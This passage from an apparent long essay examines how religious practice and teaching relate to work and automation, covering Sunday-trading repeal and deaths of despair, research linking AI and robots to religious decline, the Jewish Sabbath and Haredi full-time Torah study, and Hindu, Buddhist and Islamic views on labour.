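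Among people aged 45 to 64, repeal lowered weekly attendance by about nine percentage points. Chance alone could produce a drop that large about one time in nine, but there was much clearer evidence of a rise, of 19 points, in the share of people who described their religious affiliation as weak or absent. Deaths of despair in this age group rose by about 2 a year per 100,000 people, or 4 per cent. The increase was clearest for suicides. If all the additional deaths were among people who had stopped attending every week, about one in 5,000 of those people died each year as a result.

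Giles and colleagues then applied this to the whole country. Among middle-aged white Americans without a degree, weekly attendance fell by about ten points between 1986 and 1992. By 1995, their deaths of despair were about 5 per 100,000 higher than the earlier trend predicted. If a ten-point fall in attendance causes 2 additional deaths per 100,000, the decline in religion explains about two-fifths of the rise. The rise began before the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1996, so the drug can't have started it. The estimate is rough, because people who stop going to church when the shops open may differ from those who stop for other reasons. Many Americans left because they disliked the religious right's politics, according to research that Giles and colleagues cite.

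The Economist's *Power of the pew* suggests that legal alcohol sales on Sundays may explain some of the additional deaths. Giles and colleagues reply that the laws they studied covered commerce in general, and that states often regulated alcohol separately. They also cite an earlier study in which heavy drinking increased after repeal only among people who had been religious. The loss of a shared day off is harder to rule out as an explanation, since a shop worker who has to work on Sundays misses time with family as well as church.

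Ying Chen, Tyler VanderWeele and colleagues also linked churchgoing to fewer deaths from drugs, alcohol and suicide in a 2020 study that followed about 110,000 American health professionals. Women who attended services at least weekly were 68 per cent less likely to die from these causes than women who never attended, and the figure for men was 33 per cent. Depressed people may stop going to church, though, which would exaggerate the benefit.

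People probably lost company more than belief. The share of Americans who prayed every day hardly changed while church attendance fell. Giles and colleagues think it is unclear whether secular groups could provide the same protection. They cite research by Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam suggesting that other social activities don't easily match the effect of churchgoing on life satisfaction. Lim and Putnam traced much of that benefit to friendships within the congregation. Choirs and union branches can also lead to friendships, but fewer of them meet every week throughout a person's life.

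### Whether automation weakens religion

If regular worship helps people who lose their jobs, it matters whether they still worship when automation takes those jobs. In *Exposure to automation explains religious declines* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues argue that robots and AI themselves make people less religious.

Jackson and colleagues start their explanation from the practical uses of religion. People pray for rain, for a cure or for help with money, and they have less reason to pray once technology deals with these problems. Earlier inventions also dealt with such problems without ending religion, but Jackson and colleagues think AI is different because people see it as almost supernatural. After a one-day seminar on AI, business executives were more inclined to say that automation lets humans break the laws of nature.

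The first two studies used Gallup polls that asked whether religion was an important part of people's lives. Across 68 countries from 2006 to 2019, religiosity fell by about 3 per cent a decade in countries with many industrial robots and hardly changed in those with few. The pattern remained after the researchers allowed for national income, population, electricity and mobile phones. Across 110 American metropolitan areas, religiosity also declined faster in those that were adding robots quickly.

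These results fit the proposed explanation less well than they first appear to. Jackson and colleagues expect factory machinery, which includes most industrial robots, to affect faith less than AI does, because it seems less likely to transform human life. Something else about these places could explain the results, such as the loss of the jobs and marriages that once kept people in a congregation.

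The third study followed New Zealanders from 2009 to 2020. The odds of believing in God were 45 per cent lower for people whose jobs were well above average in exposure to AI. But the researchers measured exposure by how important programming was in each occupation, so they mainly found that programmers are less religious. A better test is to compare the same people at different times, and in that comparison the odds fell by only about 2 per cent. It covered just 5,542 people, who had each answered at least six surveys. A fourth study followed 238 workers at an Indonesian food factory that was introducing AI. Those who used AI more reported being less religious a week later, even after allowing for how religious they had been before.

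In the experiment, 1,371 people read about either three advances in AI, including ChatGPT, or three scientific topics, including photosynthesis. Those who read about AI scored 0.7 points lower on a seven-point scale of religious conviction. However, the scale measured whether people felt the reading had strengthened their conviction or brought them closer to God. A believer may well feel closer to God after reading about photosynthesis than after reading about a chatbot, without having lost any faith. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI doesn't inspire religious feeling than that it reduces it.

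Jackson and colleagues also consider other explanations. One is that people in AI jobs may spend their days on how things work instead of why they exist, and the studies found some support for this. Norris and Inglehart argue that people become less religious as their lives become more secure, whatever the technology. Religiosity tends to rise after wars and natural disasters, so by this theory people who lose their jobs to machines might become more religious, even if the people who build the machines become less so. Jackson's studies did not look separately at people who had lost their jobs to automation.

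Recent surveys offer a rough check on whether the spread of AI has sped up religious decline. Chicago Booth's *Where AI Thrives, Religion May Struggle* notes that the share of Americans who belonged to a church, synagogue or mosque fell from 70 per cent in 1999 to 47 per cent in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot. Gallup reported in 2025 that 49 per cent of Americans called religion an important part of their daily life, down from 66 per cent in 2015. But the Pew Research Center found that the Christian share of American adults, 62 per cent in its 2023–24 survey, had been fairly stable since 2019. If AI were quickly driving people from religion, the decline should have steepened after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and Pew's figures show no sign of that.

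There is also little solid evidence of a revival. Bible Society, a British charity, reported in 2025 that monthly churchgoing among people aged 18 to 24 in England and Wales had risen from 4 to 16 per cent in six years. Its figures came from an online panel of volunteers. The British Social Attitudes survey, which picks respondents at random, found no similar rise. Pew found no clear revival among young Americans either. Many people now starting work would therefore have to join a congregation after losing a job, whereas the Germans who adapted to unemployment were already going every week.

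## The Jewish Sabbath, and men who study instead of working

Observant Jews also gather to worship on a fixed day each week, the Sabbath, and their law requires them to stop work from sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday. Jewish tradition also warns against idleness, and rabbis have long argued about whether a man may study sacred texts all week and leave the work to others. In Israel, well over a hundred thousand men now study full-time instead of working.

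### Thirty-nine kinds of work

The Bible forbids work on the Sabbath but doesn't define it in detail. The Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around the year 200, lists 39 categories of forbidden work. Eleven are steps in making bread, from ploughing and sowing to kneading and baking. Others cover making cloth, preparing hides, writing, building, lighting and putting out fires, and carrying things between a private place and a public one. The rabbis connected the list with the tasks of building the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary in the desert.

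Most of the categories involve making or changing something, and the effort an act takes matters little. A man may drag a heavy table across a room, but he may not strike a match or write two letters of the alphabet. Unpaid work counts too, so gardening for pleasure is forbidden. Orthodox Jews apply the old categories to new inventions, so they don't drive or switch on appliances. But the rules restrict people more than machines, and a timer set on Friday afternoon may turn the lamps off at midnight.

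The restrictions leave people free to eat, pray, read, talk, walk and sleep. Families finish their cooking before sunset on Friday, then divide the next day between three meals and several services. Because they can't drive to synagogue, they live within walking distance of it, and many of their guests are neighbours. They keep the day even when shops are open, whereas many American churchgoers stopped attending weekly once states allowed Sunday trading.

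### Heschel's palace in time

Abraham Joshua Heschel's *The Sabbath* (1951) is the best-known modern interpretation of the Jewish Sabbath. Heschel, a rabbi who had escaped from Poland to America, thought people could find the likeness of God in time but not in space. He called the Sabbath a palace that Jews build in time every week, largely by abstaining from certain activities.

Some Romans thought the Sabbath showed that Jews were lazy, and Philo of Alexandria replied that a day off sends people back to work with new strength. Heschel disagreed with this defence, which he traced to Aristotle's view that people relax for the sake of activity. He thought people work on weekdays for the sake of the Sabbath. Pieper drew much the same distinction between leisure and a coffee break, though he thought Aristotle agreed with him.

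Heschel also saw rest as more than the absence of work. The ancient rabbis noticed that in Genesis God finishes his work on the seventh day, not the sixth, and concluded that he must have created *menuha* that day. The word means rest, but also peace and happiness. People enjoy *menuha* through good meals and fine clothes as well as prayer. Heschel admitted that the rabbis were so afraid of spoiling the Sabbath that they made rules many ordinary people could not keep.

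### If there were no working days

Philo's reasoning implies that people who never tired themselves at work would not need a Sabbath, but Heschel held that the day was never meant for recovery, so in his view they still would. A retired man who keeps the Sabbath stops writing and driving on Friday evening, though he has no employer. People in a solved world who cooked, wrote or gardened for their own reasons could also stop for a day.

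The Sabbath might mean less to people in a solved world, though. Heschel wrote that a person who stops working learns that the world "will survive without the help of man". A busy shopkeeper may need to hear this once a week, but people who no longer had to work would already know it, and might prefer a day when their help was needed.

The commandment to rest also tells people to labour for six days, and some rabbis treated this as a duty too. *A World Without Work* (Ziring, 2025) collects Jewish sources on the subject for a class about automation. In one, Rabbi Judah ben Beteira says that someone with no work should repair his neglected yard or field, if he has one. Rabbi Yose the Galilean claims that people die only of idleness, even if they fall off a roof. Ben Beteira's advice would suit someone who loses a job during the transition period, but in a solved world robots would already have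 done the repairs.

### The wife whose servants did everything

The rabbis also considered a person who had no useful tasks left. The Mishnah lists seven tasks that a wife owes her husband: grinding flour, baking, washing clothes, cooking, nursing her child, making his bed and working wool. A rich bride brought maidservants, usually enslaved, and each relieved her of some of these tasks. In the *Mishnayos Kesuvos Perek 5 Mishnah 5* translation, a wife with four maidservants may sit in a chair "like a queen".

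Two rabbis thought a wife should have something to do even if she had maidservants. Rabbi Eliezer said that even if she had a hundred, her husband could make her spin wool, because idleness leads to sexual misconduct. Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel ruled that a man who vows that his wife may not work must divorce her and pay what her marriage contract promised, because idleness leads to *shi'amum*. The word can mean boredom, but Rashi, an eleventh-century French commentator, took it to mean madness.

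The Talmud, which records later rabbis' discussions of the Mishnah, explains how the two reasons differ in practice. It gives the example of a woman who passes her time with puppies and a board game, which Rashi thought was chess. She isn't bored, so Rabban Shimon's reason doesn't apply to her, but Rabbi Eliezer's still does. Suits's utopia of games would therefore address only Rabban Shimon's concern.

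The law followed Rabbi Eliezer. Maimonides, the twelfth-century authority on Jewish law, softened it. He ruled that a rich wife should not be idle but need not work all day, and that the richer she was, the less she had to do. This resembles the finding that retired people get most of the benefit of volunteering from an hour or two a week. The Talmud also reserved a few tasks for the wife, such as pouring her husband's wine. Hadran's *Ketubot 61* explains that the rabbis considered these tasks intimate. Their value depended on who did them, as with the scarf that a father wants from his daughter.

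Rabbi Eliezer's reason is more about controlling women than about their welfare. Rabban Shimon's reason has lasted better, and Aharon Lichtenstein, a modern Israeli rabbi whom Ziring quotes, applied it to people in general, arguing that even the very rich need some work to protect them from psychological and spiritual harm. In Rabban Shimon's case, the husband has also taken away his wife's choice about whether to work, and people who retire against their will do worse than those who choose to.

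### Whether a man may study all week

The rabbis disagreed about whether men should study Torah, God's teaching, instead of working. In a Talmudic debate that Ziring includes, Rabbi Ishmael says they should combine the two. Rabbi Shimon bar Yohai objects that a man who ploughs, sows, reaps, threshes and winnows in season will never have time to study. He believes that if the Jews do God's will, foreigners will do their work for them. Having machines do that work would be less troubling.

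Abaye, a later rabbi, reported that many who followed Ishmael had succeeded and many who followed Shimon had failed. Maimonides wrote that anyone who studies and lives on charity dishonours the Torah. Modern full-time study therefore goes against some of the tradition's leading authorities. In *Is Profane Work an Obstacle to Salvation*, Stadler (2002) describes how Haredi, or strictly Orthodox, Jews in Israel have reworked traditional ideas to explain why they choose study over paid work.

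### Haredi life in figures

Israel has about 1.45 million Haredim, who make up 14 per cent of its population. About 169,000 of the men were studying full time in 2023, up 83 per cent from ten years earlier. Single men attend a yeshiva, or religious academy, and married men a kollel, which usually pays them a small stipend. The figures in the table come from Cahaner and Malach's *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel* (2025).

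| Measure | Haredim | Other Jews in Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Men aged 25–66 with a job | 54% | Over 85% |
| Women aged 25–66 with a job | 81% | About the same |
| Average gross household income a month (2022) | 14,816 shekels | 24,466 shekels |
| Families in poverty (2023) | 33% | 14% |
| Households short of adequate food (2024) | 25% | 19% |
| Births per woman (2021–23) | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Adults who volunteer | 40% | 23% |

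Despite their poverty, Haredim say they are content. According to Hidabroot's *What Determines Satisfaction in Life*, Israel's statistics bureau reported in 2018 that 98 per cent were satisfied with their lives, about ten points above the national average. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Ziring quotes, said the Haredi way of life was perhaps "the most successful experiment so far" in living contentedly without work.

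The survey supports a weaker claim than Harari's. It covered all Haredim, including men with jobs and the women who support the students. Israelis in general were more satisfied the more religious they were, so faith and community may matter more than freedom from work. In Bloomberg Businessweek's *In a Post-Work World, Israel’s Ultra-Orthodox Point the Way*, Gilad Malach also doubted the answers, because Haredim feel obliged to tell outsiders that they are satisfied. His later report with Cahaner suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, since only about a quarter of Haredim said they were satisfied with their finances, the same share as among other Jews, though they may find it easier to complain about money than about a life devoted to the Torah.

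These surveys contain little information about health. Cahaner and Malach report that Haredim are less likely than other Jews to have private health insurance, but this reflects their finances more than how often they fall ill. The community's close ties became a danger in 2020. Bloomberg Businessweek reported that COVID-19 was spreading much faster among Haredim than in secular communities, as some rabbis had been slow to stop prayers and study sessions.

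### How study replaces a job

Full-time study provides all five of Jahoda's latent benefits. A kollel typically divides the day into morning, afternoon and evening sessions, and some men study for as long as twelve hours. They usually read the Talmud aloud in pairs and argue over it, so each man has a partner who expects him to attend. They also share a larger purpose, because many Haredim believe that Torah study protects the Jewish people. A promising scholar has high status, and families compete to marry their daughters to him. The study is also regular and demanding, and there are always more commentaries to read.

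AI threatens Torah study less than it threatens mathematical research, because software that can answer any question about the Talmud still can't study on a man's behalf. Rabbi Elazar, also quoted in Ziring's collection, taught that God created people to toil at the Torah, so a student who struggles for a week over a problem that has already been solved has still done what he was supposed to do.

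### Berman's explanation

In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, the economist Eli Berman (2000) asked why fathers in poor families chose study over wages. One reason was that the army let men defer their service while they studied. But he found that they studied until the age of 40 on average, long after they had become exempt from service.

Berman's answer begins with the help that Haredim give one another, such as interest-free loans. This help works as insurance against hard times, but it could attract people who would take it and give little. The community can't observe commitment directly, so full-time study serves as proof of it, since only someone who greatly values belonging would give up years of wages. Berman treats religious prohibitions as a tax on wages that also strengthens the community. They make outside work less rewarding, which encourages people to spend their time on the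 community and on raising children.

Subsidies can then backfire. Suppose the community's help is worth 100 a year to an uncommitted man, but full-time study would cost him 120 in lost wages, so he stays away. If the government starts paying students 30, his cost falls to 90 and he joins. To keep such men out, the community has to demand more, perhaps extra years of study, until the cost is above 100 again. In an earlier version of the paper, Berman concluded that the extra sacrifice uses up the subsidy. He proposed replacing such subsidies with welfare based on need, which families would receive whether or not the father studied.

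Later events fit the idea that money affects whether Haredi men work. Their employment rate rose from about a third in 2002 to just over half by 2015, after the government cut child benefits and encouraged men to work. Cahaner and Malach think increased state support for students then helped stop the rise. Berman's theory is also compatible with sincere faith, since a man who studies only because God commands it still proves his commitment.

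### Who pays for the arrangement

Many Haredi families live on one salary, nearly always the wife's, so the students' free time depends heavily on their wives. These women often work short hours for low pay, and may also have six or seven children. They have little free time themselves, and their lives are very different from that of the woman in the Mishnah who sits in her chair like a queen.

The state also contributes. In 2020, according to Bloomberg Businessweek, a Haredi family could receive up to 5,000 shekels a month in various kinds of aid, which was roughly the minimum wage. Haredi households pay about a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households do.

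The military exemption began in 1949, when the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, excused about 400 scholars from service. To qualify, a man had to study full time and not hold a job, so some men stayed in a kollel because they could not legally leave it for work. In a 2020 survey cited by the Jewish Virtual Library, between 20 and 33 per cent of young Haredi men said they would leave to find a job if the exemption age changed. The threat of conscription may still discourage men from taking jobs. Ynet's *One in eight Israelis is Haredi* describes research that attributes the recent stall in employment partly to efforts to draft men who have official pay slips.

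Social pressure also keeps men studying. Only 16 per cent of Haredi boys take any of the national school-leaving exams, compared with 86 per cent of pupils in other Jewish schools. Those who want a different life therefore have few qualifications, like young people who leave the Amish. Yossi Levi, who grew up Haredi and became an army officer, told Bloomberg Businessweek that "there is no choice in Haredi society".

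### The dispute over the draft

In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government had no legal basis for exempting yeshiva students from military service and could not fund yeshivas for students who were due to serve. The war that began in October 2023 had left the army short of soldiers, and many Israelis resented serving while yeshiva students were exempt. Only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service in 2024. In July 2025 the two main Haredi parties left Benjamin Netanyahu's government because it had not passed a new exemption.

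A year later, parliament instead passed a seven-month freeze on arrests of Haredi men who avoided the draft. The court suspended it within a day (Bandel and Freid, 2026, *High Court freezes law shielding ultra-Orthodox draft dodgers from arrest*). All nine judges later found fault with how parliament had passed the law, and eight found that it violated equality (Jaffa, 2026, *Israeli Supreme Court strikes down ‘unconstitutional’ freeze on arrests*). That July the court was also considering tax relief for people who donate to yeshivas, which the state's representative called indirect public support (The Jerusalem Post, *High Court weighs future of yeshiva tax-benefits petition*).

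After the October 2026 election, United Torah Judaism, a Haredi party, refused to help any coalition until it had an exemption law, according to Israel National News' *Draft Law returns* (2026). i24NEWS's *Eisenkot agrees with UTJ on Torah study law, 50% Haredi draft target* (2026) reported a tentative deal with Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form a government. The deal would exempt Torah students but require the army to conscript half of each year's Haredi men within a few years. Eisenkot's legal adviser called the plan absurd. IsraelInfo reported that the party's rabbis had not decided by 5 December, and that the published terms differed substantially from the leaks.

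The dispute is likely to grow as the Haredi population grows. All Israel News reports a projection that Haredim will make up 24 per cent of Israelis by 2050, and 40 per cent of those eligible for military service.

### What a secular society could borrow

Haredi men show that people can have high status without a job, at least among neighbours who value something else more. Three-quarters of Haredim live in twelve cities, so a student's neighbours often admire what he does. If he lived among secular Israelis, who don't, he might feel the norm to work as other unemployed people do. To give people without jobs the same status, a secular society would have to change what most people admire, which is harder than building a separate community.

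Harari suggests that as machines take over jobs, people may see Haredim as a model for the future. Automation could solve part of their problem, because a rich enough state could support students without their wives' wages. But it would not settle the argument about the draft, which is about who risks their life as well as who pays.

If Berman is right that study proves commitment because a man gives up wages for it, automation could also undermine the arrangement. If there were no jobs, he would give up nothing, and the community would have to find another way to tell who was committed. An unconditional income, however, would let secular people take up study without having to prove anything.

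A history class or an amateur orchestra could easily copy some of what a kollel provides by meeting every morning and giving each member a partner who depends on them. It would be harder to copy the belief that studying protects the country, which few history students hold. Members could also leave whenever they liked, which would spare them the pressure that Levi described but make it less certain that their partners would turn up.

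## Hindu, Buddhist and Islamic teaching on work and its results

Rabbi Elazar valued a student's toil in studying the Torah whether or not it solved anything new. Some Hindu, Buddhist and Muslim teachers have taken a similar view of ordinary work, such as fighting, cooking or making rope. If the worth of such work doesn't depend mainly on its results, a machine that produces better results takes less from the worker than it seems to.

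### Why Krishna tells Arjuna to fight

The *Bhagavad Gita* is a Sanskrit poem of about 700 verses, probably around 2,000 years old. Arjuna, a warrior, is about to fight for a kingdom when he sees his cousins and teachers in the opposing army. He decides that no victory is worth killing them, says he would rather live by begging, and puts down his bow. The god Krishna, who is driving his chariot, spends the rest of the poem persuading him to fight.

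Krishna's best-known advice comes in the second chapter. As Mukundananda translates it in *Bhagavad Gita*, Arjuna has a right to perform his duties but is "not entitled to the fruits" of his actions. He must not act for the sake of the fruits, but he must not become attached to inaction either. At the start of the third chapter Arjuna asks the obvious question. If his state of mind matters more than the deed, why must he do something so terrible? Krishna gives four main reasons for acting:

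1. Nobody can stop acting even for a moment, and just keeping the body alive takes work. Someone who sits still but goes on craving things is a hypocrite.
2. Acting out of desire for results ties a person to the cycle of rebirth. Someone who acts as an offering escapes it.
3. Food depends on rain, rain on sacrifice, and sacrifice on human work. A person who enjoys the food without doing a share of the work lives in vain.
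4. People copy those they admire, so even someone with nothing to gain should work, to hold the world together.

The Indian nationalist Bal Gangadhar Tilak, who wrote his *Bhagvad Gita Rahasya or Karmayoga Shastra* in a British prison, added the practical reason that people never control the fruit of their work. A farmer can sow carefully and still lose the crop to drought, so she has little reason to judge her sowing by the harvest.

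### What Krishna could say to a translator

This advice would help the fifty-year-old translator who lost her publishers to software. If she no longer thought the world owed her a published book, an achievement gap would hurt her less. Krishna also says it is better to do one's own duty badly than someone else's well, which would give her a reason not to measure herself against the software.

But Krishna's third and fourth reasons assume that the world depends on people's work, as Arjuna's army depends on him. If machines grew the food, an idle person would no longer be living off anyone else's labour. The second reason would still apply, since a person can offer up work that nobody needs, but it will mainly persuade people who believe in rebirth. Krishna's own life is closer to a solved world than Arjuna's is, since he says he lacks nothing. He works anyway, but he explains that the worlds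 would fall into ruin if he stopped.

A later scene, in the eleventh chapter, is closer to automation. Krishna reveals his cosmic form and tells Arjuna that the enemy warriors will die even without him, because Krishna has already killed them and Arjuna need only be the instrument. Arjuna's position is much like that of the dermatologist who confirms a diagnosis her computer has already made, yet Krishna still wants him to act. A believer could conclude that a duty remains a duty when the result is certain. However, unlike the translator, Arjuna knows that a god has chosen him for the task. Krishna also promises him fame and a prosperous kingdom in the same speech, which suggests he did not expect Arjuna to have lost all interest in the fruits of his actions.

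It is also hard to do most jobs well without caring how they turn out. A surgeon who didn't care whether her patient recovered would be a bad surgeon. The usual answer is that she should aim at the patient's recovery but not at praise or money, and should keep her composure if the patient dies. This seems right, but it means the teaching can offer only limited comfort to a translator who worked for her readers, because they still won't need her even if she gives up her own reward.

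### Shankara, Tilak and Gandhi

Hindu thinkers have disagreed about how much the *Gita* favours work. In *The Bhagavad Gita*, the earliest surviving commentary, Sankaracharya (Shankara) complained that ordinary readers found contradictory doctrines in the text. He thought that work without attachment purifies the mind, but that people who reach true knowledge can stop working. Tilak replied that even the wise must keep working for the good of the world. On Shankara's view, people without jobs would have more time to seek true knowledge, which he thought mattered most, while on Tilak's they would have to find something else to do for others.

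Gandhi read the battle in the Bhagavad Gita as an allegory of the struggle inside each person. He took the sacrifice in the third chapter to mean physical labour, and wanted everyone, rich or poor, to do some in return for their food. In 1924 he said he objected to the craze for machinery rather than to machines, because people went on saving labour until thousands had no work. He made an exception for the Singer sewing machine. A lecture in the Kireet Joshi Archives presents the verse about the fruits of action as the poem's first great message but not its last. Near the end, Krishna tells Arjuna to abandon all his duties and take refuge in him alone.

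### Duties that come with birth

Arjuna has to fight because he was born a warrior. Krishna lists the duties of four classes, from priests down to servants, and tells people to keep to their own duties even if they do them badly. Someone whose family has always cleaned other people's latrines may hear this as an instruction to keep cleaning them.

B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution, came from a community that higher castes treated as untouchable. He thought the *Gita* gave the class system a philosophical defence it badly needed. In *Annihilation of Caste* (1936) he wrote that caste was "a division of labourers" as well as a division of labour, and that it ranked people and fixed their occupations before anyone knew what they could do. He also called it a direct cause of unemployment, because it kept people from changing trades when demand changed.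 Automation would make that problem worse, since under the rule about one's own duty, a weaver who has lost his trade to a power loom may not take up another.

Defenders of the poem point out that Krishna says he created the four classes according to people's qualities and actions, and does not mention birth there. On this reading, a person's own duty is the work that suits her, and she could look for different work. The reading is attractive for modern purposes but does not fit Arjuna's case very well, because Krishna does not consider whether Arjuna might be better suited to the life he proposes, which is to give up fighting and live by begging.

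### Baizhang's missing tools

The Buddha's monks begged for their food, and their rules forbade them to dig the soil or cut plants. In an early Buddhist text, a farmer tells the Buddha that he ploughs and sows before he eats, and that the Buddha should do the same. The Buddha answers that he too ploughs and sows, with faith as his seed.

Chan, the Chinese school that became Zen in Japan, has a reputation for holding that monks should work for their food. Much of that reputation comes from a story about the abbot Baizhang Huaihai (749–814), which Poceski recounts in *Monastic Innovator, Iconoclast, and Teacher of Doctrine*. Even in old age, Baizhang always went ahead of the other monks when there was labour to do. They couldn't bear to watch, so they hid his tools and asked him to rest. He said he was without virtue and had no right to trouble others. He looked everywhere for the tools, and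 when he couldn't find them, he did not eat. The saying "a day without work is a day without food" comes from this story.

Baizhang applied the saying only to himself, not as a rule against feeding idlers. His monks took over his work out of kindness. If he worked only to spare other people trouble, a machine that did his share would have solved his problem. Later Chan and Zen monks also treated labour as part of their spiritual training, and a machine can't do that training for them.

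The story is probably a legend. Poceski traces it to the Song period, which began almost 150 years after Baizhang's death. Chan writers of that time also credited him with the school's first monastic code, but Poceski finds no evidence of one from Baizhang's lifetime and concludes that it never existed. The earliest surviving code by a Chan teacher dates from 901, and the paper *Xuefeng's Code* describes it as a modest adaptation of ordinary monastic practice. Shared labour was not unique to Chan either. In 839 the Japanese pilgrim Ennin saw monks of every rank harvesting turnips at a non-Chan monastery. Large Song monasteries also drew rents from their land, so their monks could honour Baizhang's saying without depending on their own crops.

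Dogen, who brought the Soto school of Zen to Japan, left a better guide to labour as religious practice. While studying in China in 1223, he met an elderly monastery cook drying mushrooms in the hot sun. Dogen asked why he didn't leave the work to a helper, and the cook replied that other people were not him. When Dogen asked why he had to do it in such heat, the cook asked what other time he should wait for.

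An electric dryer could have dried the mushrooms, but using one would have ended the cook's practice. This is close to Benedict's view that work trains a monk in humility, and it raises the same doubt. The monks were going to eat the mushrooms, and the cook might not have stood in the sun to dry food that nobody wanted. Perhaps he would have, because Zen monks spend hours a day in seated meditation, which produces nothing anyone else can use, so they have more experience than most people of taking an unproductive activity seriously.

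### Schumacher's three purposes of work

According to *E. F. Schumacher and the Making of Buddhist Economics, 1950–1973*, a visit to Burma in the 1950s led the economist E. F. Schumacher to question Western economics. In *Buddhist Economics*, Schumacher (1966) gave work three purposes: to let people use and develop their abilities, to help them overcome self-centredness by joining others in a common task, and to produce the goods they need for a decent life. Machines can produce all these goods and still leave the first two purposes unmet.

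He therefore distinguished two kinds of mechanisation. A carpet loom is a tool that adds to the weaver's skill, because it holds the threads tight while her fingers make the pile. A power loom is a machine because it does "the essentially human part of the work", a phrase he quoted from the art historian Ananda Coomaraswamy. By this test, a dictionary is a tool for the translator, and software that drafts her translation of a whole novel is a machine. The test is harder to apply to software that drafts one difficult sentence at her request.

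Schumacher thought employers ideally want output without employees, and employees ideally want income without employment. Full automation with a guaranteed income would give both sides what they want, but he thought both were wrong to want it. John Kenneth Galbraith had suggested that a rich country could afford some unemployment if it paid the unemployed enough to live as before. Schumacher replied that this put goods before people, because a man without work lacks a kind of nourishment "which nothing can replace". He wanted governments to plan for full employment, even if that meant producing somewhat less.

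He undermined this claim a few lines later by writing that women, on the whole, do not need an outside job. If women can develop their abilities and join in common tasks without employment, men presumably can too.

Schumacher's argument may also not be very Buddhist. He began from "right livelihood", one of the eight parts of the Buddha's path, but early Buddhist texts use the term mainly to rule out harmful trades, such as selling weapons or poison. Many of the most respected people in Burma were monks, who had no jobs and lived on gifts of food. Schumacher became a Catholic in 1971, and the three purposes he gave for work are closer to Leo XIV's reasons for valuing it than to what the Buddha told the farmer.

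### Muslims who refused to earn

Early Muslims disagreed about whether a person should try to earn a living. The Quran promises that God provides for every creature, and some ascetics concluded that working for a living showed a lack of trust in him. Melchert's *Shaybānī and Contemporary Renunciant Piety* collects examples. Shaqiq of Balkh, who died around 810, reportedly taught that striving for gain was a sin. Maryam of Basra stopped seeking her livelihood when she heard God's words that her livelihood was in the sky. Dawud al-Ta'i, a gifted law student, threw his books into the Euphrates and lived on his inheritance, which he spent so slowly that the last coin paid for his shroud.

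The best-known reply is the *Kitab al-Kasb*, or *Book of Earning*, attributed to the Iraqi jurist Muhammad al-Shaybani, who died around 805. It survives only inside an eleventh-century commentary by al-Sarakhsi, and scholars can't always tell the two men's words apart. Melchert relies only on the direct quotations and thinks al-Shaybani was arguing against ascetics in his own school of law, perhaps Dawud. Bonner, in *The Kitab al-kasb attributed to al-Shaybani*, finds no hostility to radical ascetics in al-Shaybani's own sayings and thinks the hostility came from later members of the school. Al-Shaybani certainly shared some of the ascetics' values. He thought poverty was better than wealth, because nobody will have to account to God for being poor.

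He nevertheless held that seeking a living is a duty for every Muslim, as seeking knowledge is. Setia (2012) translates the commentary's reasoning in *Imam Muḥammad Ibn al-Ḥasan al-Shaybānī on Earning a Livelihood*. Worship is obligatory, and a person without food and clothing can't perform it. Anything an obligation depends on is also obligatory, so people must earn. The strength of the duty depends on what the money is for.

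| Purpose of earning | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Keeping oneself fit for religious duties | Obligatory |
| Paying debts | Obligatory |
| Supporting a wife and small children | Obligatory |
| Supporting poor, elderly parents | Obligatory, but less strictly |
| Supporting other close relatives | Recommended, and obligatory only for the well-off |
| Building up wealth | Permitted, but it is safer not to |

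This duty rests on need, as does Leo XIII's argument for a living wage. A secure guaranteed income that covered the first four rows would seem to remove the obligation to earn, though al-Shaybani did not consider that case. He did say that others have a duty to feed people who can't go out to earn a living.

Al-Shaybani's other argument, which depends less on the worker's own needs, is that potters, ropemakers and weavers help other people to worship. Muslims must wash and cover themselves before they pray, which takes a jar, a bucket, a rope for the well and a piece of cloth. If a factory without workers made the rope, the worshipper could still pray, but the ropemaker would no longer be helping. Melchert notes that this religious version of the argument from mutual need was unusual at the time, because pious Muslims more often praised self-reliance. One of Muhammad's companions, for example,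 told his wife that if she was too weak to work after his death, she should gather leftover grain from the fields rather than accept alms.

### Ghazzali's middle position

The Persian theologian Abu Hamid al-Ghazali gave up a famous professorship in Baghdad in 1095 and lived for years as a wandering ascetic. Yet in *Revival of Religious Learnings* he rejects the idea that trusting God means lying on the ground like a discarded plank. He calls this a fool's notion and against religious law, and says that anyone who expects a crop without planting it is mad.

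Ghazzali tells of a man who went to live on a mountain and vowed to ask nobody for food but to wait for God to send it. After a week he was close to death. God then told him, through a prophet, that he would get nothing until he went back among people, because God prefers to feed his servants by one another's hands. Ghazzali thought trust in God was a matter of the heart, so a merchant could go to market every day and still rely wholly on him. But he ranked the merchant below the saints who wandered in the wilderness without provisions.

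He advises people who would use the time for worship and reflection to stay at home, and those who love company and would grow restless to go out and earn. This anticipates much of what researchers have found about retirement and joblessness, and it implies that a guaranteed income could suit some people and harm others.

Ghazzali also excuses four groups from earning: people devoted to worship, mystics, scholars who teach or give legal rulings, and those who govern. After Abu Bakr became the first caliph, he kept carrying cloth to market until the Muslims gave him an allowance so that he could attend to public business. But a man may not make his family go hungry for the sake of his own trust in God. Ghazzali tells a story in which Jesus meets a man who spends all his time in worship and asks who feeds him. The man says his brother does, and Jesus replies that the brother is the better worshipper.

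For Ghazzali, practising a trade also helps to meet an obligation the whole community shares, because most people would perish if everyone abandoned the trades (quoted in Setia, 2011, *Reviving an Economics for the Common Good*). In Islamic law, once enough people have met a shared obligation, it no longer binds the rest. If machines supplied everything the community needed, this reason for working would presumably lapse as well.

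Modern Muslim writers have begun to discuss AI and work, but have produced nothing on the scale of the pope's encyclical. Islamweb's *Establishing a Company Specialized in Artificial Intelligence and Automation* is a religious ruling for someone who wanted to start such a business. Islamweb's scholars permitted it as long as the company served lawful businesses. They held that possible job losses did not change this, since many earlier inventions had also eliminated jobs. Leo XIV, by contrast, told employers that protecting jobs must remain the general rule.

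### Whether detachment keeps people in bad jobs

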